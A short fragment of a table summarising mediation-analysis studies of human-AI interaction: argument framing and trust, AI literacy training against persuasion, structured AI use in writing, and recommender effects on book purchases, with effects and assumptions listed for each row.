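| Yazan and colleagues: tone of identical arguments | About −7 points for each feature alone; almost nothing through trust | Effect of framing, and its indirect part through trust | Framing leaves the arguments intact; the decision does not affect reported trust |
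| Fan and colleagues: AI literacy game or video | 42% lower odds of persuasion; no mediation found | Effect of preparing the user | Questionnaires capture literacy and trust |
| *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*: structured or free use of AI | 32.6% of a quality loss through word count | Indirect effect on graded documents | No confounding by session, missing documents or the grader's taste for length |
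| *How Do Recommender Systems Lead to Consumer Purchases?*: recommendations or none | 12.4% higher propensity to buy, largely through books considered | Indirect effect through browsing | Eagerness to buy does not drive both browsing and buying |
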